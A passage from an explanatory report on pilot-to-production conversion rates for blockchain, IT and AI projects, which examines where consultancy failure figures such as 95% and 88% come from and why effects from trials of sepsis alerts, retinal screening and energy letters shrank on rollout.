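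Older projects were more likely to be in production than newer ones. Vadgama and Tasca's yearly percentages work out to 37 of the 125 projects begun from 2014 to 2017 being in production, or about 30%, and at most 26 of the 141 begun in 2018 or later, or 18%. Part of this difference must come from the older projects having had more time. The 30% is probably too high, because the older group is missing projects that disappeared early. A startup that closed in 2016 may have left no website to find in 2020. About 75 of the 125 older projects were still in pilot or development after at least two and a half years. A few may have gone live later, but a project that has spent that long in a pilot has probably stalled.

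The Kaplan–Meier method is a standard statistical way of handling unfinished cases. Suppose a company has started 100 pilots, 50 of them two years ago and 50 one year ago, and has not cancelled any. Five from each group, or 10%, reached production in their first year. Nine of the 45 remaining older pilots, or 20%, reached production in their second year. The chance that a pilot is still unfinished after two years is therefore 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the two-year conversion rate is 28%. A simple count gives a lower figure, 19 successes out of 100, because it includes the newer pilots, which have not had a second year yet.

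To do this for blockchain, researchers would need the date each project changed stage, but Vadgama and Tasca give only the year it began. The method also assumes that new projects are about as good as old ones. That is doubtful for 2018, when startups could easily raise money by selling digital tokens to the public. By mid-2020, 14.5% of the projects begun in 2018 had already failed, the highest share for any year.

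### Code that nobody updates

Another measure of survival is whether programmers are still working on a project. Many publish their code on GitHub, a website that stores each project in a folder called a repository. Deloitte's *Evolution of blockchain technology* covers 86,034 blockchain repositories as of October 2017. Only 8% were active, meaning someone had updated them in the previous six months. The rate was 15% for organisations' repositories and 7% for individuals'.

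The 8% is similar to the rate for software in general, since Deloitte also reports that about 90% of all projects on GitHub become idle. Anyone can create a repository for free in a minute, and many contain one person's test of an idea.

*Blockchain for social good* (Bartoletti, Pompianu and colleagues, 2018) applied the same six-month test to a more selective list of 120 blockchain projects with a social purpose, such as tracking charitable donations. Of these, 38 had published code on GitHub, and 23 of the 38 (about 60%) were still active. The listed projects had at least a public presence and a stated goal, and many were only a year or so old. The same test gave 8% for the less selective list, so the result depends heavily on which projects a list includes.

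Neither figure is a conversion rate, since programmers may stop updating a program because it works or keep improving one that nobody uses.

### Where the consultancy figures come from

The figures quoted for blockchain pilots usually come from consultancies, and several of the best-known come from one firm, HFS Research. Lacity (2018), in *Enterprise Blockchains*, wrote that only 5 to 10% of pilots were progressing to production, and cited an HFS study of 200 projects from late 2017. A year later, HFS reviewed more than 2,800 jobs that clients had hired suppliers to do. About 5% of them, or 135 projects, were in production, according to Unlock Blockchain's *HFS Research dives into Enterprise Blockchain market and its providers*.

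*HFS Top 10 Enterprise Blockchain Services 2020* (Gupta, Duncan and colleagues, 2020) put the share of enterprise blockchain engagements in production at under 5% for 2018 and 16% for 2019. The total number of engagements grew from about 2,350 to 4,200 in the same period, so the number in production must have risen from fewer than 120 to about 670. The share probably rose because many projects that were unfinished in 2018 had had time to go live, not because pilots had become three times better in a year. It was therefore wrong to read the 5% as a 95% failure rate.

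The 16% could be too high or too low. Twelve suppliers provided the information for a ranking that gave them credit for the number of their engagements and for clients with live systems, so they had a reason to count generously. HFS also counted a blockchain as in production if it was running alongside the old system, as almost all of the live ones were, though a client that still runs its old system may not depend on the blockchain. The 4,200 engagements also included advisory work, such as helping a client decide whether to use blockchain. Much of that work was never a pilot, so including it lowers the rate. *Enterprise Blockchain Adoption* (Gupta, 2018), a conference talk for HFS, had likewise treated advice as the first of five stages.

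The often-quoted 14% comes from the same firm's *State of Enterprise Blockchain Market 2020*. Gupta, Snowdon and Mondal (2020) worked with Wipro, which sells blockchain services, to survey 318 senior executives and review 940 blockchain initiatives. They don't explain how they chose the initiatives, or whether the 14% is a share of the initiatives or of the executives' answers. Three-quarters of the initiatives were less than two years old. Almost all the live systems ran in parallel with an older one, as they did at the suppliers in the HFS ranking.

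CXOToday repeated the 14% figure but also wrote that only 10% of projects were on the path to production. The 10% seems to come from a different finding, that about 10% of enterprises had reached the point of struggling to turn a successful pilot into a full system.

*Taking Blockchain from Proof of Concept to Production* (Wilson, 2020), a Constellation Research report, states that 80 to 90% of enterprise blockchain projects "never proceed beyond proof of concept or pilot". The public summary gives no sample, dates or method, and the full report costs $2,300. "Never" is also a strong claim for January 2020, when most of the initiatives that HFS and Wipro had reviewed were less than two years old.

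Gartner (2020), another research firm, predicted that 80% of supply-chain blockchain initiatives would remain at the proof-of-concept or pilot stage through 2022. Digital News Asia's *Enterprises, don’t be too sanguine about blockchain* quotes a Gartner analyst who had asked 56 banks about blockchain and found one with a system in production. The analyst also claimed that 99% of proofs of concept were dead ends. However, one in 56 is a share of banks, so it can't establish a rate for projects. If each bank had run five proofs of concept and put one into production, every bank would have a live system, but the conversion rate for projects would be only 20%.

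CIO's *Early blockchain success will be limited* reports that Gartner analysts expected companies to maintain fewer than 12% of proofs of concept over two years. The analysts added that a company may still learn something from a proof of concept that goes no further, such as that an older technology would do the job better.

Everest Group (2020) reported that 79% of projects had completed their pilots but only 7% had gone into production in 2020. About 9% of completed pilots therefore reached production, unless the 7% excludes systems that went live in earlier years.

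Security Boulevard's *9 Reasons Blockchain Projects Fail (And How to Succeed)* (2023) opens with the claim that at least 95% of enterprise blockchain projects fail. This may be the old HFS figure inverted, with every unfinished project counted as a failure.

Better evidence for a low rate comes from *A Serverless Distributed Ledger for Enterprises* (Sedlmeir, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), which describes interviews of an hour or more with 1,092 companies between 2017 and 2019. About 27% of the companies had tried to build something with a distributed ledger. Companies abandoned 90% of the trials that used Hyperledger Fabric, popular blockchain software for companies, and the rest were unfinished or looked unlikely to succeed. Companies mostly blamed cost and complexity. A proof of concept typically took six to twelve months, and many cost more than $1 million.

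Vadgama and Tasca found nearly the opposite for the wider Hyperledger family, with 36.2% of projects in production and only 1.7% failed. The most likely explanation is that companies will tell an interviewer about failed trials that they would never mention on a website. But Sedlmeir and colleagues also stood to gain from bad news about existing blockchains, because they were proposing a replacement. Nearly all of their interviewees already bought cloud services, and may have been quicker than other companies to lose patience with software they had to run themselves.

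| Source | What was counted | Result | What the result lets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vadgama and Tasca | 271 supply-chain projects, mid-2020 | 23% in production | Products on sale without users |
| Gupta and colleagues (suppliers) | About 4,200 engagements, 2019 | 16% in production | Systems running beside an older one |
| Gupta and colleagues (with Wipro) | 940 initiatives and 318 executives | 14% in production | Systems running beside an older one |
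| Sedlmeir and colleagues | Hyperledger Fabric trials, 2017–2019 | 90% abandoned | Trials at any stage, including early prototypes |

Even a strict count of live systems would show only which ones were running at the time. A 2019 count would have included TradeLens, which closed less than four years later.

### Why the average cost overrun misleads

Researchers have much more data on ordinary IT projects, but most of it concerns budgets. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, compared the planned and actual costs of 1,471 projects. The average overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by 200% on average, so the rest must have come in about 8% under budget on average. Adding 27% to every budget would therefore give most projects too much money and the worst ones far too little.

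Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, examined 5,392 projects and found that cost overruns followed a power law. Above some threshold *m*, the chance that an overrun is larger than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*α*. This distribution has a heavy tail, so extreme overruns are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. A smaller *α* means a heavier tail.

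Suppose *m* is 50% and *α* is 1.5, which are invented values. Among projects that overrun by more than 50%, about 35% will overrun by more than 100%, and about 3% by more than 500%. The median overrun in this group is 79%, but the mean is 150% because a few very large overruns raise it. If *α* is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the sample average tends to rise as researchers add projects.

Something similar seems to have happened with the real data. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) gives a mean overrun of 73% for IT projects, nearly three times the 2011 figure. Yet 18% of projects were in the tail, close to the earlier one in six, and these overran by 447% on average. The two samples differ in more than size, so this isn't a clean test. Still, an average that can nearly triple while most projects look much the same is a poor basis for a budget.

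Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from connections between the parts of a system. In their computer simulation, a fault in one component forces changes in others, which cause more faults. The Australian exchange's project followed this pattern when the engineers' fix for slow transactions ran into limits on how much data could go through at once. A small pilot has fewer connections, so there are fewer ways for such a chain to start.

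If each project has an 18% chance of landing in the tail of cost overruns, a company that runs ten independent projects has about an 86% chance (1 − 0.82^10) of having at least one there. But cost data can't show how many projects reach production. Phoenix went live and became far more expensive afterwards, and a cheap project can stay within budget and never be used.

### The dispute over the CHAOS reports

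For decades, people have cited figures from the Standish Group, an American research firm, to support the claim that most IT projects fail. Its first *CHAOS* report (1994) drew on 365 survey responses about some 8,380 software applications. It classed 16.2% of projects as successful, 52.7% as "challenged" and 31.1% as cancelled. A project counted as successful only if it finished on time and on budget with all the originally planned features.

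Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006), in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, doubted the Standish report's average cost overrun of 189%. Other surveys from the 1980s and early 1990s had found overruns of about a third. They noticed that Standish sometimes described the 189% as the final cost relative to the estimate, which would make the overrun 89%. They also found an account in which Standish said it had collected the data by asking executives to share stories of failure. If so, the sample would not have been representative of ordinary projects.

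In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) criticised Standish's definition of success. They applied it to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and concluded that it measured how well people had estimated, and penalised only underestimates. If two teams each build the same useful system for £1 million, and one had estimated £950,000 and the other £2 million, Standish's rules class the first project as "challenged" and the second as "successful", although the first team's estimate was much better. An organisation can therefore raise its success rate just by padding its budgets.

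Standish did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders can't settle the matter by repeating its analysis. The criticisms mean that 16% is not a reliable figure for the share of projects that work, though they don't prove that IT projects usually go well.

Standish's 1994 figures are more useful for estimating how many projects reached operation. Challenged projects were late, over budget or short of features, but they were complete and operational. Together, successful and challenged projects made up 69% of the sample, even though it probably leaned towards failures. *A Replicated Survey of IT Software Project Failures* (El Emam and Koru, 2008) found lower cancellation rates, of about 16% in 2005 and 12% in 2007. The survey relied on what IT staff chose to report, so it may have missed some embarrassing cases.

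### A starting rate

These counts support a starting estimate that about 10 to 30% of enterprise blockchain projects that reach a proof of concept or pilot will be in production within three years. The top of the range comes from the 2014–2017 projects in Vadgama and Tasca's list, which had more time than most, but publicity and a loose definition also raised their rate. The bottom is close to what Everest Group's figures imply and somewhat higher than the interviews by Sedlmeir and colleagues suggest. The HFS figures of 14 and 16% fall in between. Rates of 5% or less mostly date from 2017 and 2018, when few projects had had time to finish.

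This range is a judgement, not a confidence interval, because none of the lists is a random sample. The lower half is more realistic if "production" means that people depend on the system, or if the system is useful only once competitors join.

Roughly 70 to 90% of ordinary IT projects become operational in some form, often late or over budget. Most of these projects enter the statistics only after somebody has approved a budget and decided that the organisation needs the system, whereas many blockchain pilots began because a manager wanted to find out what the technology could do. Whether this range or the blockchain range is the better reference class for another technology depends on which of these two kinds of project it involves.

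## Trials that succeeded and then lost their effect on rollout

A system may do less good in production than it did in its trial. To find out how much less, researchers have to measure the same result in both the trial and wider use, and few organisations pay for the second measurement. The best data come from an American energy-saving programme whose operator ran more than a hundred trials of nearly identical letters. Medicine also has some useful cases, because hospitals record what happens to patients whether or not anyone is studying a new tool.

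### A letter about electricity

The American company Opower sends households a two-page letter on behalf of their electricity supplier. The letter includes a bar graph comparing the household's electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size, and tips for using less. Opower almost always randomly assigns households to receive the letter or join a control group, so the difference between the groups measures the letter's effect. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) compares 111 of these trials at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the United States.

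Opower's first ten trials covered 508,000 households at sites across the country, and the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% over the first year. Despite this apparently excellent evidence, the next 101 sites averaged only 1.26%, about a quarter less, and the 46 sites that started after January 2012 averaged 1.05%. In an earlier academic proof of concept, researchers hung energy comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, and the effects were three to six times as large as in Opower's first ten trials.

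Allcott tested whether good data on the first ten sites could have predicted the fall in savings. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others, and they made up 12% of homes at the early sites and 36% at the later ones. This difference implied that the later sites would save about 0.24 points more. One standard statistical adjustment therefore predicted savings of about 1.9%, which was less accurate than making no adjustment. Another method's prediction was 0.41 points too high. In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560–920 million.

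These adjustments used household characteristics, but much of the difference was between utilities. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas tended to sign up early, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many for-profit utilities waited until others had shown that the letters worked, or until states tightened their energy-saving rules. Their customers responded less, perhaps because they trusted the company less. Within a utility, managers often started with heavy users, who had more to cut, and each later group saved about 0.09 points less than the one before.

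This could happen without anyone cheating. Opower's founders talked to 50 to 100 utilities to find the first ten that agreed. Starting with the most responsive customers also makes sense for a company that can't reach everyone at once. But the utility characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline between earlier and later sites, so a careful analyst who adjusted for them would still have been too optimistic. A random sample of sites predicted the overall average better than the same number of sites taken in the order they joined. A company with 100 offices may therefore learn more from a few offices drawn at random than from many volunteers.

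The letter was nearly the same at every site, so poor installation or training can't explain the decline. A system that depends on local staff and data can get worse in more ways, and could easily lose more than a quarter of its effect.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

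*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that hundreds of hospitals were already using. Across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, the model had an area under the curve of 0.63. It raised alerts for 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis, and doctors had recognised many of these cases without help. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert would have been most useful.

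Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the start of each case from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients.

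If a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood test, and the patient's risk score jumps at 12:15, an evaluation that counts that score credits the model with finding what the doctor already suspected. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 63% when researchers used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model was largely picking up the doctors' suspicions. Its useful effect, warning staff about patients they had overlooked, was probably weak from the start and did not fade during the rollout. Epic's original test could not reveal this weakness.

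The new version Epic released in 2022 has done much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the model performed about as well outside the company. All four health systems had first adjusted the model using their own past patients' records.

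False alarms remain common. At an alert threshold low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold that did this was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its nurses too many alerts. The study was not designed to show whether the new model saves lives. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one.

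### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, who may take up to ten weeks to reply. Google developed a system that could read a photograph in under ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

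Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses using the system at 11 Thai clinics. Google's engineers had trained the model on high-quality photographs and set it to reject poor ones to guard against wrong diagnoses. But the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections caused more delays, and one nurse described a morning when staff could screen only ten patients in two hours.

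The laboratory accuracy figure still held for the pictures the system accepted. But a system that rejects 20% of pictures and is right about 90% of the rest gives an immediate, correct answer for only 72% of all pictures (0.8 × 0.9). This lower figure matters to patients because those whose pictures are rejected have to take another day off work.

During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected pictures alongside patients' medical records, which spared some patients an unnecessary trip (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). But this meant that the clinics needed time from the specialists whom the system was supposed to relieve.

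The system remained accurate in Thai clinics. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. It caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked every picture as a safety measure, and it raised about as many false alarms as they did. The trial excluded patients whose eyes the staff could not photograph, so it provides little evidence about the hardest cases. Clinics that adopt the system to save specialists' time will also want to stop having them check every picture.

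More recent results from India are mixed. Google's system has now supported more than 600,000 screenings. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 patients and found that the system caught 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. Several of the researchers work for Google, but a random sample from routine use is much better evidence than a set of pictures chosen for a test.

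Other products have done far worse. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compares several systems for possible use in Indian public clinics. Depending on the system, the software caught about 60 to 98% of diseased eyes and cleared 14 to 96% of healthy ones. A clinic that bought the wrong product could send most of its healthy patients to a specialist. A good result for one retinal system is therefore weak evidence about another.

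### Uganda's halt to mobile health projects

Aid agencies, universities and companies have tested so many small health technologies in poorer countries that people in the field call the problem "pilotitis". In 2012 the Ugandan government ordered a halt to mobile health projects across the country, including pilots. *E-Learning for Medical Education in Sub-Saharan Africa and Low-Resource Settings* explains that the government was reacting to what it saw as chaos and wanted time to set technical standards and align projects with its national health strategy.

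Each of these pilots may have looked reasonable by itself. Suppose three charities each give a clinic a phone app, one for pregnant women, one for malaria and one for HIV. Each app takes a nurse 20 minutes a day, and each pilot's evaluators conclude that better records are worth the time. With all three apps, the nurse loses an hour a day and may have to enter the same pregnant woman three times. No single pilot would measure this combined burden, which grows each time another pilot succeeds.

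*Barriers and opportunities to implementation of sustainable e-Health programmes in Uganda* reports a national rollout led by the government. In 2011 the health ministry introduced one electronic reporting system in all 112 districts to replace paper reports. Many local pilots in Uganda never became routine, however, and *Implementing mHealth Interventions in a Resource-Constrained Setting* attributes this to a shortage of trained support staff and public money. The evidence on these pilots concerns projects that didn't spread, and unlike the evidence from Opower's trials, it doesn't include a measured effect that shrank.

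Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues found similar problems in a much richer health system. In *Beyond Adoption* (2017), they followed six technology programmes in British health and social care for up to three years. They also cite a Norwegian audit, which found that 75% of hospitals had adopted remote care in principle, but fewer than 1% of outpatient consultations in the relevant specialties were remote in 2013.

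The researchers used these cases and earlier studies to build a framework called NASSS (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability). It has seven parts: the illness, the technology, its value to developers and patients, the people who have to use it, the organisation, the wider setting of law and funding, and how all of these change over time. They class each part as simple, complicated or complex, where "complex" means unpredictable and hard to break into separate tasks. Complicated programmes were difficult but possible to establish, while those that were complex in several parts rarely, if ever, became routine.

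Alarms that older people wear around the neck were the only widely used patient technology in the study. They are simple devices, and the local councils already had call centres and care teams to support them. Of 11 people with dementia whom staff considered suitable for a satellite tracker, seven agreed to try one and three were still using one after 18 months, although staff had adapted the device and their own routines to each person.

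The framework is a good list of questions for planning a rollout, but it is not yet proven to predict the outcome. Greenhalgh and colleagues developed it partly from the same six programmes it explains so well, and they call for further testing.

### Four ways to lose an effect

The cases suggest four mechanisms that can make a rollout disappoint after a good trial.

The sites most willing and able to run a program are the first to try it. Opower's early utilities had unusually receptive customers, and hospitals that host medical trials are often unusually good at the treatment. Allcott cites two large trials in the 1990s of surgery to clear a blocked artery in the neck, which were open only to experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials went well and use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. When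 a company tests an AI agent with a team that volunteered, the result may be just as hard to repeat elsewhere.

During a trial, staff quietly make up for the system's faults. In one of Greenhalgh's British programmes, a trial of home monitoring for heart failure, patients measured their own weight, blood pressure and heart rate. A research nurse they knew phoned some of them unofficially to keep them involved. The calls helped the trial, but a hospital that later buys only the monitoring equipment won't have them. Thai nurses likewise spent time retaking or editing photographs that Google's system had rejected. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that successful demonstrations often depended heavily on such workarounds and on a few enthusiasts, and that organisations underestimated the work involved when they planned a wider service.

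Inputs in ordinary use can differ from those in a trial, as the Thai clinics' dim photographs did, and they can also change after a successful launch. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the model may have performed worse because the mix of patients had changed, though even accurate alerts could have overwhelmed a short-staffed hospital. Language models have a similar problem with people's questions. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes chatbots that identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but did worse than a Google search when volunteers wrote the prompts. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but confirming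 this requires testing them with ordinary users.

Support costs rise with scale. Suppose each Ugandan clinic needs two hours of technical help a week. A pilot with three clinics needs six hours, which an engineer on the project can fit in without anyone noticing. A programme with 300 clinics needs 600 hours, or 16 full-time engineers, in a country with few of them. Several of the organisations that Greenhalgh and colleagues studied did not seem to realise that they had to budget for support as well as the technology. The two apps for families who look after a relative show the difference support can make. The developer of one assumed that nobody would need training or help, and fewer than five families ever used it actively. A charity offered the other with invitations and a helpdesk, and more than 1,000 families signed up. The costs of IT projects are also heavy-tailed, so a few pilot sites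 may give no hint of how much the most expensive sites will cost.

These mechanisms can reinforce one another. A site that volunteers early probably has cleaner data and more staff to fix mistakes, so its results won't show problems that later sites can't avoid. The mechanisms also need different remedies. Better engineering may help a system process dim photographs, but it can't make an unwilling office as cooperative as one that volunteered.

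### When a pilot understates the value

A pilot can also make a tool look less useful than it is, because staff usually add the tool to their existing work instead of reorganising the work around it. The tool then saves little time and may give staff a few extra tasks.

The clearest example is NaIA-RD, a Spanish system for reading retinal photographs. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* of diabetic retinopathy, a review article, a study of more than 42,000 patients compared screening before and after family doctors started using the system. The doctors caught more disease with its help. When the system worked autonomously, it cut clinicians' workload by more than three-quarters and missed no sight-threatening cases. A pilot that used the system only to help doctors would have missed most of that reduction.

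The evidence from sepsis is weaker. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts Epic's first model with TREWS, a warning system from Johns Hopkins University. The TREWS developers worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start to fit it into hospital routines, and a trial at several sites found fewer deaths from sepsis. But TREWS also differed from Epic's model in its training data and its definition of sepsis, so its fit with hospital routines may explain only part of its success.

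Video calls had existed for years, but telemedicine seemed to be stuck until the COVID-19 pandemic suddenly made it risky to visit a doctor in person. Family doctors in many countries then rapidly adopted remote consultations, only a few years after the Norwegian audit. *Global evidence on the rapid adoption of telemedicine in primary care* sets out to review this change. Stalled pilots are therefore not enough reason to write off a technology, although its later adoption doesn't show that the pilots' estimates of its value were wrong at the time.

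A pilot can both understate the time a tool will save after rollout and overstate the quality of its work. In the invented shop from earlier, suppose a clerk takes six minutes to handle a refund alone and two minutes to check one the agent has prepared. During the pilot, clerks check every refund, so the agent saves four minutes on each. If they later check only one in ten, the average saving rises to 5.8 minutes. But if the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong and clerks catch 80% of the mistakes in the refunds they check, the share of customers who get a wrong refund also rises, from 1% in the pilot to 4.6%.

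## Company surveys of AI pilots and where their failure rates come from

Few companies measure what an AI pilot achieved, so most figures about AI in business come from surveys of managers. These surveys have put the failure rate anywhere from 2.5% to 95%. Much of the difference arises because some researchers counted companies while others counted projects, and unfinished projects were often counted as failures.

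### The 95% from Project NANDA

The 95% figure comes from Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reported in *The GenAI Divide* that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Between January and June 2025, they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They called the findings preliminary.

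The other 5% matches a chart of how far organisations had got with custom or task-specific tools, such as software for processing insurance claims. The chart shows that 60% had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had one in production. So 80% had never run a pilot and can't have failed at one. Of every 20 organisations that had run one, five reached production, so on these numbers the failure rate among those that tried is 75%.

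Even 75% may be too high, because Challapally and colleagues counted a custom tool as successfully implemented only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the invented kitchen-appliance shop, the refund agent saved clerks four minutes on each of 50 requests, or more than three hours a day. If the clerks spent that time answering the phone, the wage bill would stay the same and the shop's accounts would show no return. A company that never measured how long the work took beforehand couldn't show a return either, however useful the tool was.

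The samples are also small. Five percent of 52 organisations is two or three. If three succeeded and the 52 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16%. The one-quarter success rate among organisations with pilots is even less certain, because 20% of 52 is only about ten organisations, and three successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65%. People who attend industry conferences are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

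Some pilots also had little time to scale up. According to a summary by OIC, large companies in the study took nine months on average to scale up a tool, while mid-sized ones took 90 days. At that pace, a large company that began a pilot after September 2024 would still have been working on it when the research ended.

Challapally and colleagues blamed the failures on generic tools that don't learn from or adapt to how a company works. The obvious remedy is an agent with a memory, which is close to what their group, Project NANDA, works on. Their diagnosis could still be right, and many managers would recognise it, but a group with a different speciality might have looked harder at budgets or staffing.

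Sources that repeat the figure describe it differently. VoxBooster (2026) presents it as a share of $30–40 billion in spending, while OIC presents it as a share of pilots. OIC also describes the evidence as 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees, which does not match the report's account of its sources.

### Where "88% of agents" comes from

In 2026, software company blogs also repeated the claim that 88% of AI agent pilots never reach production, but they disagreed about its source. *88% of AI Agent Pilots Never Reach Production* (wowhow, 2026) credits a study by Forrester Consulting and Anaconda, a company that sells tools for programmers. UD (2026) credits Anaconda's annual survey and says that Forrester and an MIT Sloan panel independently replicated the result. Velocity Software Solutions' *Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) credits Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software,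 but ITPro (2026) reports that Dynatrace found roughly half stuck at the pilot stage.

Digital Applied's *Why 88% of AI Agents Fail Production* (2026) attributes its 88% figure to an analysis of "hundreds of AI agent initiatives", but doesn't list the projects or describe a method. It divides the failures among seven causes. One cause, poor governance, covers agents that reached production and were later shut down, so those agents don't belong in a count of agents that never got there. In another article, Digital Applied credits the 88% to Forrester and Anaconda instead.

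The study Anaconda commissioned from Forrester, *Total Economic Impact*, examines the return that customers might get from Anaconda's own platform. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that three-quarters of business leaders say they are adopting agents and that "only a small minority" have them in meaningful production. These findings are compatible with a low conversion rate, but they describe companies rather than individual pilots, and many of those companies may have started only recently.

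Negrea's blog post *Why 88% of AI Agents Never Make It to Production* started from a finding that 11% of companies had agents in production and called the rest "roughly an 88% failure rate". The rest is actually 89%, and it includes companies that had never tried an agent. Negrea's company, HyperSense Software, has since replaced the post with *AI Agents in Production*, which traces the 11% to a 2025 Deloitte study. In that study, another 14% of organisations had agents ready to deploy, 38% were piloting them and 30% were exploring the idea. If every organisation with an agent in production or ready to deploy had also run a pilot, 63% had at least reached the pilot stage, and 17% of those had an agent in production. The other 83% were still piloting or about to launch, so most had not failed. The new article concludes that no single failure rate fits every agent project.

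The rewrite corrected another figure. Negrea had written that research by RAND, an American think tank, showed that over 80% of AI projects never reach production. In the new version, RAND notes that "by some estimates" more than 80% fail, which is a weaker claim and is about projects failing rather than never reaching production.

The most likely source of the 88% figure is a survey that wasn't about agents. In 2024, the market-research firm IDC asked companies how many AI proofs of concept they had run and how many had gone live. Lenovo's *CIO Playbook 2025* (2025), commissioned from IDC, reports 23 proofs of concept and three launches for Asia and the Pacific, and the edition for Europe and the Middle East reports 41 and five. SoftwareSeni's *Why 88 to 95 Percent of Enterprise AI Pilots Never Reach Production* cites global figures of 33 proofs of concept and four launches, which means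 about 12% went live and 88% did not.

Each retelling made the result sound more final. IDC's *Time to Make the AI Pivot* (2024) described a similar pattern, in which a typical company had launched dozens of proofs of concept and put fewer than six into production "so far". CIO&Leader dropped that qualification when it headlined an interview with a Lenovo manager *88% of AI projects never leave the lab*. By 2026 the proofs of concept were being described as agent pilots, although many of the originals must have been much simpler systems, since few companies had agents to test when those began.

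### How the same rate rose to 46% in a year

ITdaily's *From test to production and a love of hybrid* quotes Ewa Zbrorowska, a research director at IDC, as saying that barely 10% of proofs of concept had reached production in the previous year's research, compared with almost half in 2025. In January 2026, Lenovo announced a figure of 46%. The failure rate had therefore fallen from 88% to 54% within about a year, so the 88% was not a fixed rate.

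AI models improved a lot in that time, and companies learned how to use them. But Zbrorowska also said that companies were starting fewer proofs of concept, which can raise the rate even if the projects get no better. Suppose a company starts 40 proofs of concept in 2024 and launches five of them that year. In 2025 it starts 12 and launches eight systems, six of which began as proofs of concept in 2024. Dividing each year's launches by that year's starts gives about 13% for 2024 and 67% for 2025. But only 13 of the company's 52 proofs of concept (25%) have gone live, including two of the 12 started in 2025 (17%).

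A change in the denominator can therefore look like progress. To rule this out, IDC would have to follow the projects from each starting year separately. A higher launch rate also doesn't guarantee that people use what was launched. TechEdt's *Lenovo* reports that about half of large Asian companies' pilots reach production and that the intended users adopt only half of those, so about three pilots in four don't lead to a system that its intended users adopt.

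### What Deloitte's 25% means

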